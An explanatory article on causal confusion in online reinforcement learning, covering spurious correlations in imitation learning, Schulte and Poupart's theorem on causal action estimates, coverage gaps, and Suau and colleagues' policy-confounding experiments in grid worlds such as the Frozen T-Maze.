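# Causal confusion in online reinforcement learning

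## Reinforcement learning, causes and correlations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error from a numerical reward. In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns while acting in its environment, so it produces its own training data. Causal confusion occurs when the agent comes to rely on a feature that accompanied reward, or good actions, in that data but does not cause them. The problem can go unnoticed until the feature and the reward stop occurring together, when the agent can fail at a task it seemed to have mastered.

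### The agent and its task

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T and a reward function R. When the agent takes action a in state s, T gives the probability of each possible next state and R(s, a) gives the reward. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that what happens next depends on the past only through the current state and action.

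*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) illustrates this with a toy task. An agent moves left or right along a corridor of seven cells, with a key at the beginning and a door at the end. It receives a reward of +1 for reaching the door with the key, nothing for reaching it without the key, and -0.01 for every step. The state is factored, which means it is made up of separate variables, here the agent's location and whether it holds the key. Each combination of values counts as one state, so the corridor has fourteen. The number of states grows quickly as variables are added, and twenty yes-or-no variables give more than a million.

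A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions; for each state it gives the probability of each action. The agent's aim is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The value of a state s under π is the expected sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

when the agent starts in s and follows π from there. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead adds about 0.35. The action value Q(s, a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π afterwards.

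The agent is not given T or R, so it has to learn about them by acting. If it always takes the action that has looked best so far, it may never discover a better one, so it also needs exploration, which means taking some actions partly to learn from them. The simplest form of exploration is to act at random a small fraction of the time. The rule the agent uses to choose actions while gathering data is its data collection policy, which can differ from the policy it is trying to learn.

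On-policy methods update a policy using only data that the policy itself has just produced. Off-policy methods can also learn from actions that another policy chose. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (Schulte and Poupart, 2024) describes a common arrangement in which the agent stores its experience in a replay buffer and keeps using data from all its earlier policies to train the newest one. Both kinds of method are online as long as the agent keeps acting. In offline learning, the learner uses a dataset that was collected once and cannot add to it. Some writers use these terms differently. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) uses "off-policy" for learning from offline data that a different policy or agent generated.

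An agent can keep a table with one entry per state when there are fourteen states, but not when the states are camera images, so it then uses a function approximator. This is typically a neural network that takes the state variables as input and outputs values or action probabilities. What the network learns in one state carries over to similar ones. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) point out in *Bad Habits* that such a network will learn to ignore variables that seem unnecessary for estimating values and choosing actions. They describe the outcome as a state representation Φ, a function that keeps some of the variables and drops the rest, so the agent treats states that differ only in a dropped variable as the same state. In the corridor, Φ might keep the location and drop the key.

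Designers often want this, since most of what a camera records has no bearing on the task. But the network learns only from its training data, where a variable that is essential to the task may be redundant, and another may predict reward without helping to produce it.

### Seeing and doing

To say precisely what "having nothing to do with producing it" means takes some notation from causal inference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* entry has a convenient everyday case. When the air pressure over a region drops, the column of mercury in a barometer falls, and shortly afterwards a storm arrives. A causal graph represents this with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects: one arrow runs from pressure to the barometer, another from pressure to the storm, and none connects the barometer and the storm. Pressure is a common cause of both, a confounder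 of the relation between them. (Some writers, Schulte and Poupart among them, keep the word "confounder" for common causes that the learner does not observe, and a dispute further on turns partly on this.)

Suppose the pressure drops on one day in five, the barometer always registers it, and storms follow on 80% of the low-pressure days and 5% of the others. Anyone who sees a low reading should then expect a storm with probability 0.8. But a person who forces the mercury down by hand has learned nothing about the weather, and should expect a storm with the probability it has on any day, 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.2. In symbols:

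P(storm | reading = low) = 0.8
P(storm | do(reading = low)) = 0.2

The expression do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to x from outside. Schulte and Poupart explain that this deletes every arrow into X on the graph and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. X is a cause of Y if setting X to different values changes the probabilities of Y. A correlation between X and Y is spurious if it would disappear when X is set in this way.

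The word "spurious" is slightly misleading, because the correlation is real and the barometer is a good forecaster. It will even predict well on fresh data from the same source, which is the usual test in machine learning. The correlation fails only when something disturbs the mechanism behind it. An agent is always liable to disturb that mechanism, because it acts on its environment and its behaviour changes as it learns.

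### An imitator that saw more and did worse

The term "causal confusion" comes from research on imitation learning. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine introduced it in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, presented at a workshop in 2018. The version published at NeurIPS a year later kept the title, but its text renamed the phenomenon "causal misidentification", a name that did not catch on.

They studied behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, in which a network is trained on records of an expert's behaviour to predict the expert's action from the situation. In their example, a car's dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network trained on images that include the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, so it learns to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of braking. This network drives badly on the road,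 where nobody else is pressing the pedal. A network that never saw the dashboard drives well because it has to rely on the pedestrian ahead to predict braking.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced this with Atari video games. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded its play, and trained two imitators with identical architectures on the recordings. One saw the ordinary screen, while the other saw the same screen with a small number in the corner indicating the expert's previous action. In Pong, where each side plays to 21 points and the score is the difference, the first imitator scored 15.0 and the second −4.0. The extra number also cut the reward from 80.9 to 24.8 in UpNDown and from 39.5 to 30.5 in Enduro.

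The Pong imitator with the number on its screen still predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better than the imitator without it. Experts in such games tend to repeat their last action, so copying the number predicts their next action very well. But when the imitator plays for itself, the number shows its own last action, so a policy that copies the number keeps repeating the same action regardless of where the ball is.

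The experimenters planted the misleading variable here, but de Haan and colleagues also cited a case where nobody had planted one, using Wang and colleagues' results on driving in the game Grand Theft Auto V. An imitator with access to the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one without, but drove a shorter distance (144.92 against 268.95). It also had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38), although those counts varied so much that they prove little alone. The pattern is the same as in Pong, but Wang and colleagues did not test which inputs the network was using, so the results suggest causal confusion more than they demonstrate it. De Haan and colleagues then proposed a remedy that uses interventions to search for the right causal graph.

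Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attributed the failures in these experiments to covariate shift rather than to causal confounding. Covariate shift is a difference between the inputs a policy receives in training and those it receives in use, and it grows as the policy's own mistakes feed back into its inputs. The supposed confounder is the previous state and action, which the imitator can observe. They argued that because nothing is hidden, P(action | do(state)) equals P(action | state), and there is no confounding to correct. In their view, behavioural cloning would recover the expert given a sufficiently flexible model and unlimited data that reach every state.

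They seem to be right on the narrow point about confounders. But the imitator still relies on something that does not cause the expert's actions, and real datasets do not cover every state. The objection usefully shifts attention from hidden variables to gaps in the data. Practitioners still encounter the problem under both names. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) mention driving policies that learn from the speedometer that a stopped car stays stopped, and call this whole family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning".

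### Three situations

In 2019, De Haan and colleagues found evidence that practice might cure causal confusion. They tested generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), in which the imitator acts in the environment and adjusts its behaviour until it resembles the demonstrations. Adding the previous action to GAIL's input made no significant difference to its training curves, and they concluded that causal confusion was not an issue for it. The evidence is thin, since GAIL took about 1,500 episodes on Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, and never beat chance on the Atari games. Still, one would expect practice to help, because an agent that acts for itself constantly carries out interventions and so should not keep relying on the brake light by mistake.

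Lyle, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Resolving Causal Confusion in Reinforcement Learning via Robust Exploration*, an ICLR workshop paper, that "contrary to popular belief", causal confusion can also occur in online reinforcement learning, and can lead to catastrophic failure when conditions change only mildly. They emphasized the role of the data collection policy. When exploration is insufficient, they found, many algorithms become causally confused, including some with a PAC-MDP guarantee, a formal bound on how often an algorithm acts clearly worse than optimally.

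This claim is easy to confuse with claims about two neighbouring situations, in which the agent's data come from someone else.

In imitation learning, the learner copies an expert's choices and may never see a reward. The variables that mislead it are typically observable, like the number on the Pong screen. Problems begin when the learner's actions replace the expert's and the old correlations stop holding.

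The situation is different when an agent learns from a fixed dataset with hidden confounders, because the agent that produced the data saw something the learner cannot see. Schulte and Poupart give the example of a driver who reacts to the tail light of the car in front, while the learner's data contain only the positions and speeds of the other cars. The tail light influences both the driver's action and the outcome, so the learner will misjudge what braking achieves. *Causal Flow Q-Learning for Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, by Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, describes the same mismatch in datasets where the expert acted on exact state information but the learner gets blurry images. The performance of leading offline methods drops sharply in this setting.

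Neither more data of the same sort nor correcting for covariate shift helps against a hidden confounder. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a one-step route-choice problem. In training conditions, the confounded policies score 0.721 and 0.688, while the expert scores 0.750. This gap is comparable to evaluation noise, so there is almost no warning of the problem. When the hidden factor shifts at deployment, the learned rule becomes wrong, and reweighting the recorded situations cannot fix it. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats hidden confounding as a separate problem from causal confusion, which concerns nuisance variables that the learner observes.

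The situations are not perfectly distinct. A fixed dataset can mislead a learner even without a hidden variable, because a policy built on a spurious correlation looks optimal when most of the data contain that correlation, as Gupta, Rudner and colleagues (2023) observe in *Can Active Sampling Reduce Causal Confusion in Offline Reinforcement Learning?*.

Online learning, the case Lyle and colleagues had in mind, has no expert and no handover. The agent may observe every variable that matters, including everything its own choices depend on, and still lack coverage, meaning it has not seen the combinations of state variables and actions that would distinguish one hypothesis from another. If two variables have matched in every state the agent has visited, its data cannot show which of them the reward depends on, and more steps along the same paths will not change that. The agent's own policy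 may be what keeps the two variables matched, an effect that Suau and colleagues named policy confounding. Suau takes this to be the difference from the earlier work on imitation, where the agent has no part in creating the correlation. Unlike the other learners, an online agent collects its own data, so it can visit the missing combinations if its way of exploring takes it there.

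## Whether acting on the environment protects an agent from confusion

Schulte and Poupart formalized the intuition that an agent learns about causes by acting. They proved that in online learning, the reward probabilities an agent estimates from experience always give the causal effects of its actions, and concluded that causal models have the most to offer in offline learning. The theorem is sound and rules out one source of error. But it concerns the effects of actions, whereas a causally confused agent is wrong about features of the state.

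### Why an agent can trust its own actions

An action and a later outcome can be correlated merely because something else influences both, as with a barometer and a storm. The later outcome cannot have caused the action, so Schulte and Poupart look only for common causes. A learner that observes a common cause can hold it fixed.

Their central lemma makes this exact. Let S be a set of observed variables that includes every direct cause of the action A. Then for any outcome Y,

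P(Y | S = s, A = a) = P(Y | S = s, do(A = a)).

A causal graph gives the probability of a complete set of values as a product in which each variable's factor is the probability of its value given its direct causes. The intervention do(A = a) deletes the action's factor, P(a | causes of A), and leaves the others alone. The left-hand side is the probability of Y, s and a together, divided by the probability of s and a together. Since s fixes the causes of A, the action's factor is the same number throughout the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels and leaves the right-hand side. This works only if the factor is not zero, so the policy must sometimes take action a in situation s.

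Schulte and Poupart illustrate the lemma with an athlete and a coach. A player is close to the goal or not, healthy or injured, and faces a goalkeeper who is fit or unfit, each with probability 1/2. The player shoots only when close and healthy. A shot scores only if the player is close and healthy and the goalkeeper is unfit. The athlete knows whether they are injured, so for the athlete

P(score | close, healthy, shoot) = 1/2
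P(score | close, healthy, do(shoot)) = 1/2

The coach sees positions and shots but not injuries:

P(score | close, shoot) = 1/2
P(score | close, do(shoot)) = 1/4

*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning*, the slides for a talk by Schulte and Poupart, tells the story of a Vancouver hockey coach who sees the Edmonton Oilers score on half their close shots. He orders his own players to shoot whenever they get close, and blames them when they score on only a quarter. The Oilers he saw had chosen to shoot, so they must have been healthy, but a player ordered to shoot is healthy only half the time, which makes the chance of scoring 1/2 × 1/2.

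The mistake carries over to long-term values. Suppose the coach considers a policy of shooting half the time when close, and a player who holds back has a 50% chance of staying close for another try. The coach's observed probabilities give this policy a value of 1/3, while the causal ones give 1/6. For the athlete, the two values are equal. Schulte and Poupart prove that when the lemma's condition holds, the reward probabilities, the transition probabilities and the action values computed from them are all causal.

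An online agent sees everything that influenced its actions, because the policy that gathers the data and the policy being learned take the same observations as input. Occasional random actions are harmless, as is a replay buffer filled by the agent's own earlier policies. A learner can also see everything that influenced the actions when it learns offline. For example, AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, first learned from records of games by human masters, and the whole board is visible to the learner.

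The journal version, *When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* (Schulte and Poupart, 2025), states the condition as whether the learning agent could itself execute the policy that generated the data. The coach could not, because the athlete's policy depends on health. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines violations of this condition in Atari games with hidden confounders. It reports that a method designed for confounding beat the standard deep Q-network, which learns action values with a neural network, in every game where the data-gathering policy and the learned policy received different inputs.

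### Actions and features

Schulte and Poupart note that one can define an intervention on any variable, including the player's health or distance from the goal, but in reinforcement learning they intervene only on the action. This matches what an agent can do, since it can randomize its actions but cannot directly set the features of its state, which result from the environment and its own earlier behaviour.

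Suppose an agent observes two features, X and Z, each of which is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. The reward equals X. Z is a marker that has no effect on anything, but it agrees with X in 98% of the states the agent visits.

| X | Z | Share of visited states | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 49% | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 49% | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0 |

Among the states with Z = 1, the reward is 1 in 49 cases out of 50. If someone sets Z to 1 by hand, X stays as it was and is still 1 only half the time. So

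E[reward | Z = 1] = 0.98
E[reward | do(Z = 1)] = 0.5

The theorem holds throughout this example. Nothing is hidden, so for each combination of X and Z the agent's estimate of an action's effect is causal. But the theorem does not justify reading 0.98 as the effect of Z, because Z is not an action.

Acting can still help an online agent correct a false belief about a feature if some action changes that feature separately and the agent takes that action. Suppose an action switches Z on and leaves X alone. An agent that believes Z produces the reward will try the switch, and the theorem guarantees that the data from those attempts correctly show that switching achieves nothing. In the states where X was 0, the switch also creates the combination in the last row of the table. Many features have no such switch, such as the weather for a driving agent.

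An agent that keeps a separate estimate for each row of the table would not need the switch, because the last row alone shows that Z without X earns nothing. But this row makes up only 1% of the data, so errors on it add little to a function approximator's training loss. A learner that always predicts 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25. One that uses only Z can reduce this by 92%, to about 0.02.

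Schulte and Poupart discuss a misleading feature in the context of imitation learning. They return to the dashboard brake light and accept that an imitator can go wrong by relying on the light even when it has the same observations as the expert, so the learner can be confused even though the theorem's condition is met. They suggest that the imitator should instead match what the expert would do if someone set the state from outside, P(action | do(state)), which is an intervention on features, and they leave this to future research. They do not extend the point to an online agent learning from reward. The spurious correlations they warn of in their conclusion are between an agent's decisions and the states or rewards that follow. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they likewise warn of misleading estimates of expected reward when the learner cannot execute the data-gathering policy, and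 do not mention spurious state features.

### Combinations that never occur

The athlete may also be unable to tell whether their health affects the chance that a shot goes in, because they shoot only when healthy and so have no experience of shooting while injured. For a different purpose, Schulte and Poupart give one model in which health has this effect and another in which it does not. Under the athlete's policy, the two models produce exactly the same data. They differ only for an injured player who shoots from close range, who never scores in the first model and scores half the time in the second. The lemma does not help here, because the action's factor is zero and P(score | close, injured, shoot) is undefined.

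The example with X and Z has the same gap if the two features agree in every visited state. The last two rows of the table are then empty, and four rules fit the data perfectly:

- the reward equals X
- the reward equals Z
- the reward is 1 only when both are 1
- the reward is 1 when either is 1

No estimator can use these data to tell X from Z. An estimator may still pick the right rule, but only through luck or a preference its designer built in. Coverage is therefore a separate requirement from the absence of hidden confounders. The theorem guarantees that there are no hidden confounders, but its only assumption about coverage is that the action has occurred in the state in question.

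In practice, coverage is a matter of degree. Suppose a combination that would separate the hypotheses appears with probability 0.001 at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of missing it for 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 steps. One sighting may be enough when rewards are deterministic, as they are here, but noisy rewards require many more.

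Assuming independence overstates the agent's chance of seeing a rare combination. Its steps depend on one another, and the probability of the combination changes as the policy changes. If that probability starts at 0.001 and shrinks by 1% with every step, the expected number of sightings over an unlimited run is only 0.1, and the agent has about a 90% chance of never seeing the combination. Extra steps help only while the agent still has a reasonable chance of leaving its usual paths.

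Random exploration does not guarantee that an agent will soon reach a state where X and Z differ. Consider an agent with four actions that acts at random 10% of the time, which satisfies the theorem's condition. At each step, it takes any particular action that its current policy would not choose with probability 0.025. If reaching a state where X and Z differ requires three such actions in a row, the probability of success is 0.025³, or one in 64,000 attempts. The agent's estimates for the actions it does take are causal from the first step, but it may train for a very long time without the data it needs to distinguish X from Z.

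### When the learner drops a variable

The lemma requires the learner to condition on every cause of the action. A neural network may not use all of these causes, even if the agent's sensors supply them.

Schulte and Poupart say that one benefit of a causal model is that it lets an agent ignore irrelevant variables. For example, a driver deciding whether to brake can ignore their own brake light. They count a variable as irrelevant to a decision if it carries no further information about the reward or the next state once the action and its causes are known. Dropping such variables is safe when the causal model is correct, but an agent that judges irrelevance from its own data can wrongly drop a variable that matters. If X and Z have always agreed in that data, X carries no information about the reward beyond what Z carries, so X counts as irrelevant even if it is the only cause of the reward.

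An agent can also lose the theorem's protection by dropping a variable from its own representation. Suppose the athlete's earlier policies took health into account, so that all the shots in its replay buffer were taken when healthy. A newer network that learns from this buffer but no longer represents health has the same problem as the coach, because it can't observe a common cause of shooting and scoring. It estimates that a shot from close range scores with probability 1/2, but if the athlete shot at every opportunity, the probability would be 1/4.

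In an on-policy agent, this error disappears once the policy stops using the dropped variable. The variable then no longer influences the actions, so observed and causal probabilities agree again for the reduced state. But those probabilities depend on the mix of states that the agent's behaviour produces. Bareinboim and colleagues point out that in an MDP, the reward and transition probabilities for a complete state stay the same under any intervention on the actions. This does not extend to part of a state. If X and Z agree 98% of the time, the expected reward given Z = 1 is 0.98. If the agent's behaviour or starting point changes so that they agree only 60% of the time, it falls to 0.6. The expected reward given X = 1 and Z = 1 is 1 in both cases.

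A missing variable can make an agent fail even when it handles everything else perfectly. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a two-stage medical treatment in which the right choice at the second stage depends on the patient's condition at the start. A policy that uses only the patient's current condition succeeds half the time, while one that also uses the initial condition always succeeds, even though the environment and its causal mechanisms are the same for both.

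### How far the two camps disagree

Recent overviews of causal reinforcement learning contain both positions, sometimes within the same text. Briglia's doctoral project summary, *Causal Learning and Reasoning in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, takes a position close to Schulte and Poupart's. It associates the successes of reinforcement learning with full observability, on-policy interaction and online learning, and describes policies as brittle to confounding outside those conditions. The survey *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023) is more cautious, saying that agents can "sometimes" estimate the causal effects of the interventions their policy specifies, but may struggle to identify stable mechanisms from a limited set of environments and tasks.

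*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this question most explicitly. The survey ranks decision problems by difficulty and places the fully observed MDP without confounding at the easy end, where "Standard RL applies". It says that an agent needs causal inference once there are hidden confounders. But it also warns that policy confounding can arise "even without latent variables", because an agent's behaviour limits the paths it experiences, and that narrow exploration can reinforce misleading correlations. In its example, a self-driving car trains in sunny California, learns that a blue sky means it is safe to accelerate, and fails in overcast Seattle. The car could fail this way even if its sensors had access to everything relevant, including the road.

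These statements are compatible if "applies" means that standard methods find the right action values given a complete state and enough data about every state and action, but they conflict if it means that an agent in a fully observed environment needs no further protection. The survey's own experiments support the first, narrower reading. In them, da Costa Cunha and colleagues added spurious features to CartPole, a simple task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and tested a version of a standard algorithm built to ignore those features. It closed 99.8 to 100% of the performance gap they measured. This suggests that the spurious features caused the gap, but it provides little evidence about how an agent could learn which features to ignore, because the designers built that knowledge in.

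The apparent conflict is partly about terminology. Schulte and Poupart use "confounder" only for unobserved common causes, so they can say that online learning has none, while the policy confounding that Suau and colleagues describe needs no hidden variable. Both claims can be true of the same agent, which may observe every cause of its actions while its behaviour keeps X and Z matched in all its data.

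The remaining disagreement is about where causal reasoning is worth the effort. Schulte and Poupart's advice to concentrate on offline learning is reasonable if the main danger is misjudging an action because of a hidden variable. It is too optimistic for an agent that explores narrowly or compresses its state, and practical agents often do both. Schulte and Poupart also see a possible use for causal reasoning online. Their directions for future work include the "exciting new possibility" that an online agent could use its exploration to experiment on the causal structure among state variables. Lyle and colleagues had proposed exploration with a similar purpose three years earlier, as a remedy for causal confusion.

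## How a settled policy makes a relevant variable look unnecessary

An agent that explores widely at the start of training can still end up with narrow data, because it repeats the actions it learns will earn reward until its data consist of the same few trajectories, or sequences of states and actions. On those trajectories, a variable that matters to the task may always go together with another, so a neural network can stop using the first without losing any reward. This is how policy confounding arises. Suau and colleagues compare the resulting habits to those of someone who sets off for the grocery store on a Sunday and drives to work. Their paper appeared as a preprint in 2023 and won an award at the first Reinforcement Learning Conference in August 2024.

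### A maze where location replaces memory

The main example is a small grid world called the Frozen T-Maze. In the starting cell, the agent sees a green or purple signal. It then has to travel right to reach either a green goal or a purple goal. It receives +1 for reaching the goal that matches the signal and -1 for reaching the other, and it loses 0.1 for every step. The agent always sees its location but sees the signal only in the starting cell. Its input includes past observations, so it can still look up the signal later.

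An agent that moves at random needs both the signal and its own location to predict its reward. It moves the same way whichever colour it saw, so its location gives no information about the signal.

This changes once the agent has learned a shortest path to each goal. After a green signal it moves up and follows the upper route, and after a purple signal it moves down and follows the lower one. If the two signals are equally likely, then under this policy

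P(signal = green | upper route) = 1
P(signal = green | do(upper route)) = 1/2

Anyone who sees the agent on the upper route can tell that the signal was green, but someone who puts the agent there learns nothing about the signal. The signal corresponds to the air pressure in the barometer example because it determines which goal gives a reward and, through the agent's first action, where the agent will be. The agent's location corresponds to the barometer reading.

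From the second step onwards, the agent can therefore choose the right goal from its location alone. This shortcut works only if the two paths do not overlap, since the agent cannot infer the signal from a cell that lies on both. The maze has other shortest paths, so the agent may settle on a pair that overlaps.

To test whether agents had formed this habit, Suau and colleagues put a patch of ice in the middle of the maze, which makes an agent slide from the upper cell to the lower one or vice versa. An agent that saw green now ends up on the lower route, where the signal had always been purple late in training. If it relies on location, it heads for the purple goal and receives -1. The ice changes only the agent's path, not the rule connecting signals to goals.

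The slide has the same effect as moving up or down twice, which the agent could have done in the original maze. Suau and colleagues therefore call this a failure of out-of-trajectory generalization, which means acting well in states that are possible in the training environment but off the agent's usual paths. They contrast it with the broader problem of coping with a new environment. Suppose an office robot has learned to fetch coffee and make copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine through a corridor, but one day the corridor is blocked, so it goes through the printer room and returns with copies instead of coffee. This is an out-of-trajectory failure because the route through the printer room had always been available. A wet floor or a request for a glass of water would be outside the robot's training altogether.

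### What a representation has to keep

Some definitions make it possible to say exactly what has gone wrong. A state s gives the value of every variable, including past observations if the task requires memory. As before, a representation Φ(s) keeps some of these variables and drops the rest. It is a Markov representation if, for every state s, action a and next state s′,

R(s, a) = R(Φ(s), a)
P(Φ(s′) | s, a) = P(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a)

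Once the kept variables are known, the dropped ones add no information about the reward or the next values of the kept variables. An agent can drop them and still correctly predict the consequences of any policy.

A Markov representation is minimal if removing any of its variables would break one of these equations. The signal, the current location and the latest action form a Markov representation of the maze, but it is not minimal because the action is unnecessary. The signal and the location alone form a minimal one. A variable is superfluous if it belongs to no minimal representation.

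These conditions apply to every state, including those the agent never visits. Suau and colleagues also define a weaker version for a particular policy π. A representation is π-Markov if the two equations hold for the set S^π of states that π visits and the actions it takes there, with probabilities computed under π. It is π-minimal if removing another variable would break this weaker condition.

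A minimal representation contains just the variables the task requires. An agent following a particular policy never needs more than these, and it may need fewer. At the extreme, an agent that always stands still can predict everything without using any variables, because its location and reward never change. An optimal policy can also make variables unnecessary. In the maze, location alone is a π-minimal representation under the optimal policy after the first step. Suau and colleagues expect this kind of redundancy to be common where past actions strongly influence later states, because those states then contain information about the decisions that led to them.

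One of their supporting results also describes what can happen during training. If an agent stops taking some actions and adds no new ones in any state, it visits no additional states, so the set of variables it needs for accurate predictions can stay the same or shrink, but it cannot grow.

### The definition and the theorem

A policy π confounds a representation Φ if, for some state and action, at least one of these holds:

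R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a)
P^π(Φ(s′) | Φ(s), a) ≠ P^π(Φ(s′) | do(Φ(s)), a)

The left-hand sides describe what happens in states that the policy visits. The right-hand sides set the kept variables from outside and consider every state with those values, whether or not the policy visits it. For an agent that follows the optimal policy and represents only its location, the reward at the green goal is +1 on the left. On the right it could be +1 or -1, because the signal could have been either colour. This use of do() is stricter than in the barometer example, where it gave a single average probability, because here all the matching states have to agree.

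Theorem 1 states that if a policy has a π-Markov representation with fewer variables than a minimal representation (a proper subset of them), the policy confounds it. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the policy does not confound the smaller representation.
2. Then, for given values of the kept variables and a given action, the reward is the same in visited and unvisited states, and so are the probabilities of the next kept values.
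3. These are the two conditions for a Markov representation, so the smaller representation is Markov.
4. But it lacks at least one variable from a minimal representation, and by definition nothing can be removed from a minimal representation without breaking the Markov conditions.

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition. Suau acknowledges in the 2025 paper that, strictly speaking, only Markov representations satisfy the conditions for being unconfounded. A representation that omits an essential variable therefore counts as confounded even if it predicts badly under the current policy and the agent has reason to improve it. A representation that is π-Markov but not Markov is more worrying, because it makes no errors on anything the agent encounters and the problem therefore doesn't show up in the training reward.

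The theorem shows that a smaller representation can be good enough for the agent's usual states while being wrong elsewhere. Whether a network will learn such a representation during training is an empirical question.

A π-minimal representation can include a superfluous variable as well as omit a necessary one (Proposition 2). Suau and colleagues illustrate this with a grid called Watch the Time, in which the agent must reach a goal worth +1 while avoiding pink cells worth −0.1 each. It can see its location and the number of steps taken. If it moves at random, only its location predicts the reward. But if the starting cell and the sequence of moves are fixed, the step count determines the location, so the agent could choose every move from the step count alone. One unexpected delay would then make it take all its later moves from the wrong cells. The example was inspired by earlier observations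 of agents relying on irrelevant features that tracked their progress. It is only an existence proof, and Suau and colleagues did not train agents on it.

### When counterexamples become rare

Strictly, the theory requires some actions to have a probability of exactly zero, since otherwise the policy would still occasionally visit every reachable state. Neural network policies usually give every action at least a small probability, so location alone is never quite π-Markov in the maze, because the agent will sometimes take the wrong route. How often this happens is what matters in practice.

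Suau calculated this for Key2Door, the corridor with a key at one end and a door at the other. The agent starts at location 2 and has to go back for the key before heading to the door, which is just past location 6. The table shows how likely the agent is to have the key when at location 6, for five policies that differ in how often they take the best action. There are only two actions, so a policy that takes the best one half the time is completely random. The last column, a further calculation from these figures, gives the chance that the agent has the key on every one of 32 visits to location 6, if the visits are independent.

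| Chance of taking the best action | Chance of having the key at location 6 | Visits without the key, per 1,000 | Chance that 32 visits are all with the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.832 | 168 | 0.3% |
| 60% | 0.931 | 69 | 10% |
| 70% | 0.982 | 18 | 56% |
| 80% | 0.997 | 3 | 91% |
| 90% | 0.999 | 1 or fewer | 97% or more |

The correlation is strong even under the random policy because the agent starts closer to the key than to location 6, so it usually finds the key first. As the policy improves, the agent almost never reaches location 6 without the key. In Suau's experiments, each update of the network uses a batch of 32 recorded steps. Even if all 32 steps came from location 6, a batch from an agent that takes the best action 80% of the time would usually contain no example of being there without the key.

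Moving right from location 6 earns a reward of 1 with the key and nothing without it. A network that ignores the key and always predicts a reward of 1 is wrong on 17% of these moves under the random policy, but on at most about 0.1% under the best policy in the table. If the agent then starts at location 6 without the key, it will go straight to the door and earn nothing.

Conversely, *Explore-Go* (2024) argues that learning a policy over more of the reachable states makes an agent less likely to exploit correlations that hold only in training.

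### Why a network might stop using the signal

A simplified version of the maze shows why the training data no longer favour the right variable. Let X be +1 for a green signal and -1 for a purple one, and let L be +1 on the upper route and -1 on the lower route. Suppose the network chooses the green goal when the score

w_L·L + w_X·X

is positive, and the purple goal when it is negative. The weights w_L and w_X determine how much it relies on location and on the signal. On the agent's usual paths, L always equals X, so the score depends only on the sum of the weights.

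While L equals X, a network with w_L = 0.3 and w_X = 0.7 behaves the same as one with w_L = 0.7 and w_X = 0.3, and both always choose correctly. After the ice has moved the agent to the other route, L equals -X. The first network's score is then 0.4·X, so it still picks the right goal, but the second's is -0.4·X, so it picks the wrong one.

But this does not explain why a network that has learned to use the signal would stop using it when it could keep weights that already work. Suau and colleagues suggest that the network may "forget" that the signal mattered under its earlier policies. Neural networks are prone to this because new training changes the same weights that store earlier learning. Once the agent has settled on its paths, it keeps training on them, and no new examples correct the network if its use of the signal fades.

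They see little reason for an agent to pick up spurious correlations while its policy is still changing, and expect the problem to begin mainly when it commits to one policy. But they allow for exceptions, and suggest that confounding early in training may prevent an agent from improving further. In the Key2Door figures, location already predicts the key well when the agent moves at random, which also suggests that the risk can begin earlier.

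### What happened to trained agents

Suau and colleagues tested the theory in three grid worlds: the Frozen T-Maze, Key2Door and Diversion. They trained agents in the original version of each and regularly tested them in an altered version that forced the agents off their usual paths. They averaged the results over 10 training runs, each with a different random seed.

Their version of Key2Door differs slightly from the one Suau used in 2025. The agent cannot see whether it has the key and has to work this out from its past locations. In training, it always starts at the left end of the corridor, near the key. In the altered version, it starts in the second-to-last cell, where it always had the key during training.

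Policy confounding can occur even when nothing is hidden from the agent, as Diversion shows. The grid has seven columns and two rows, and the agent's input gives its exact position, with seven binary digits for the column and one for the row, so it needs no memory. The best path runs along the top row, so the row never changes once the agent has settled on this path, and the network can learn to ignore it. In the altered version, a diversion sign forces the agent into the bottom row. The row is still part of its input, but a network that ignores it will act as if the agent were in the top row.

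The clearest failures came from proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used on-policy method. In these experiments, it collected 128 steps of experience with its current policy, trained on them three times in batches of 32, and then collected new data. In all three worlds, PPO's average return at first rose in both the original and the altered environments. Later, as the agents settled on particular paths, their return fell in the altered environments but stayed high in the original ones.

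The early rise suggests that the agents had learned something that worked off their usual paths and then lost it through further training. If they had done badly in the altered environments from the start, the reason might simply have been that those environments were too hard. The training return alone would not have shown the decline.

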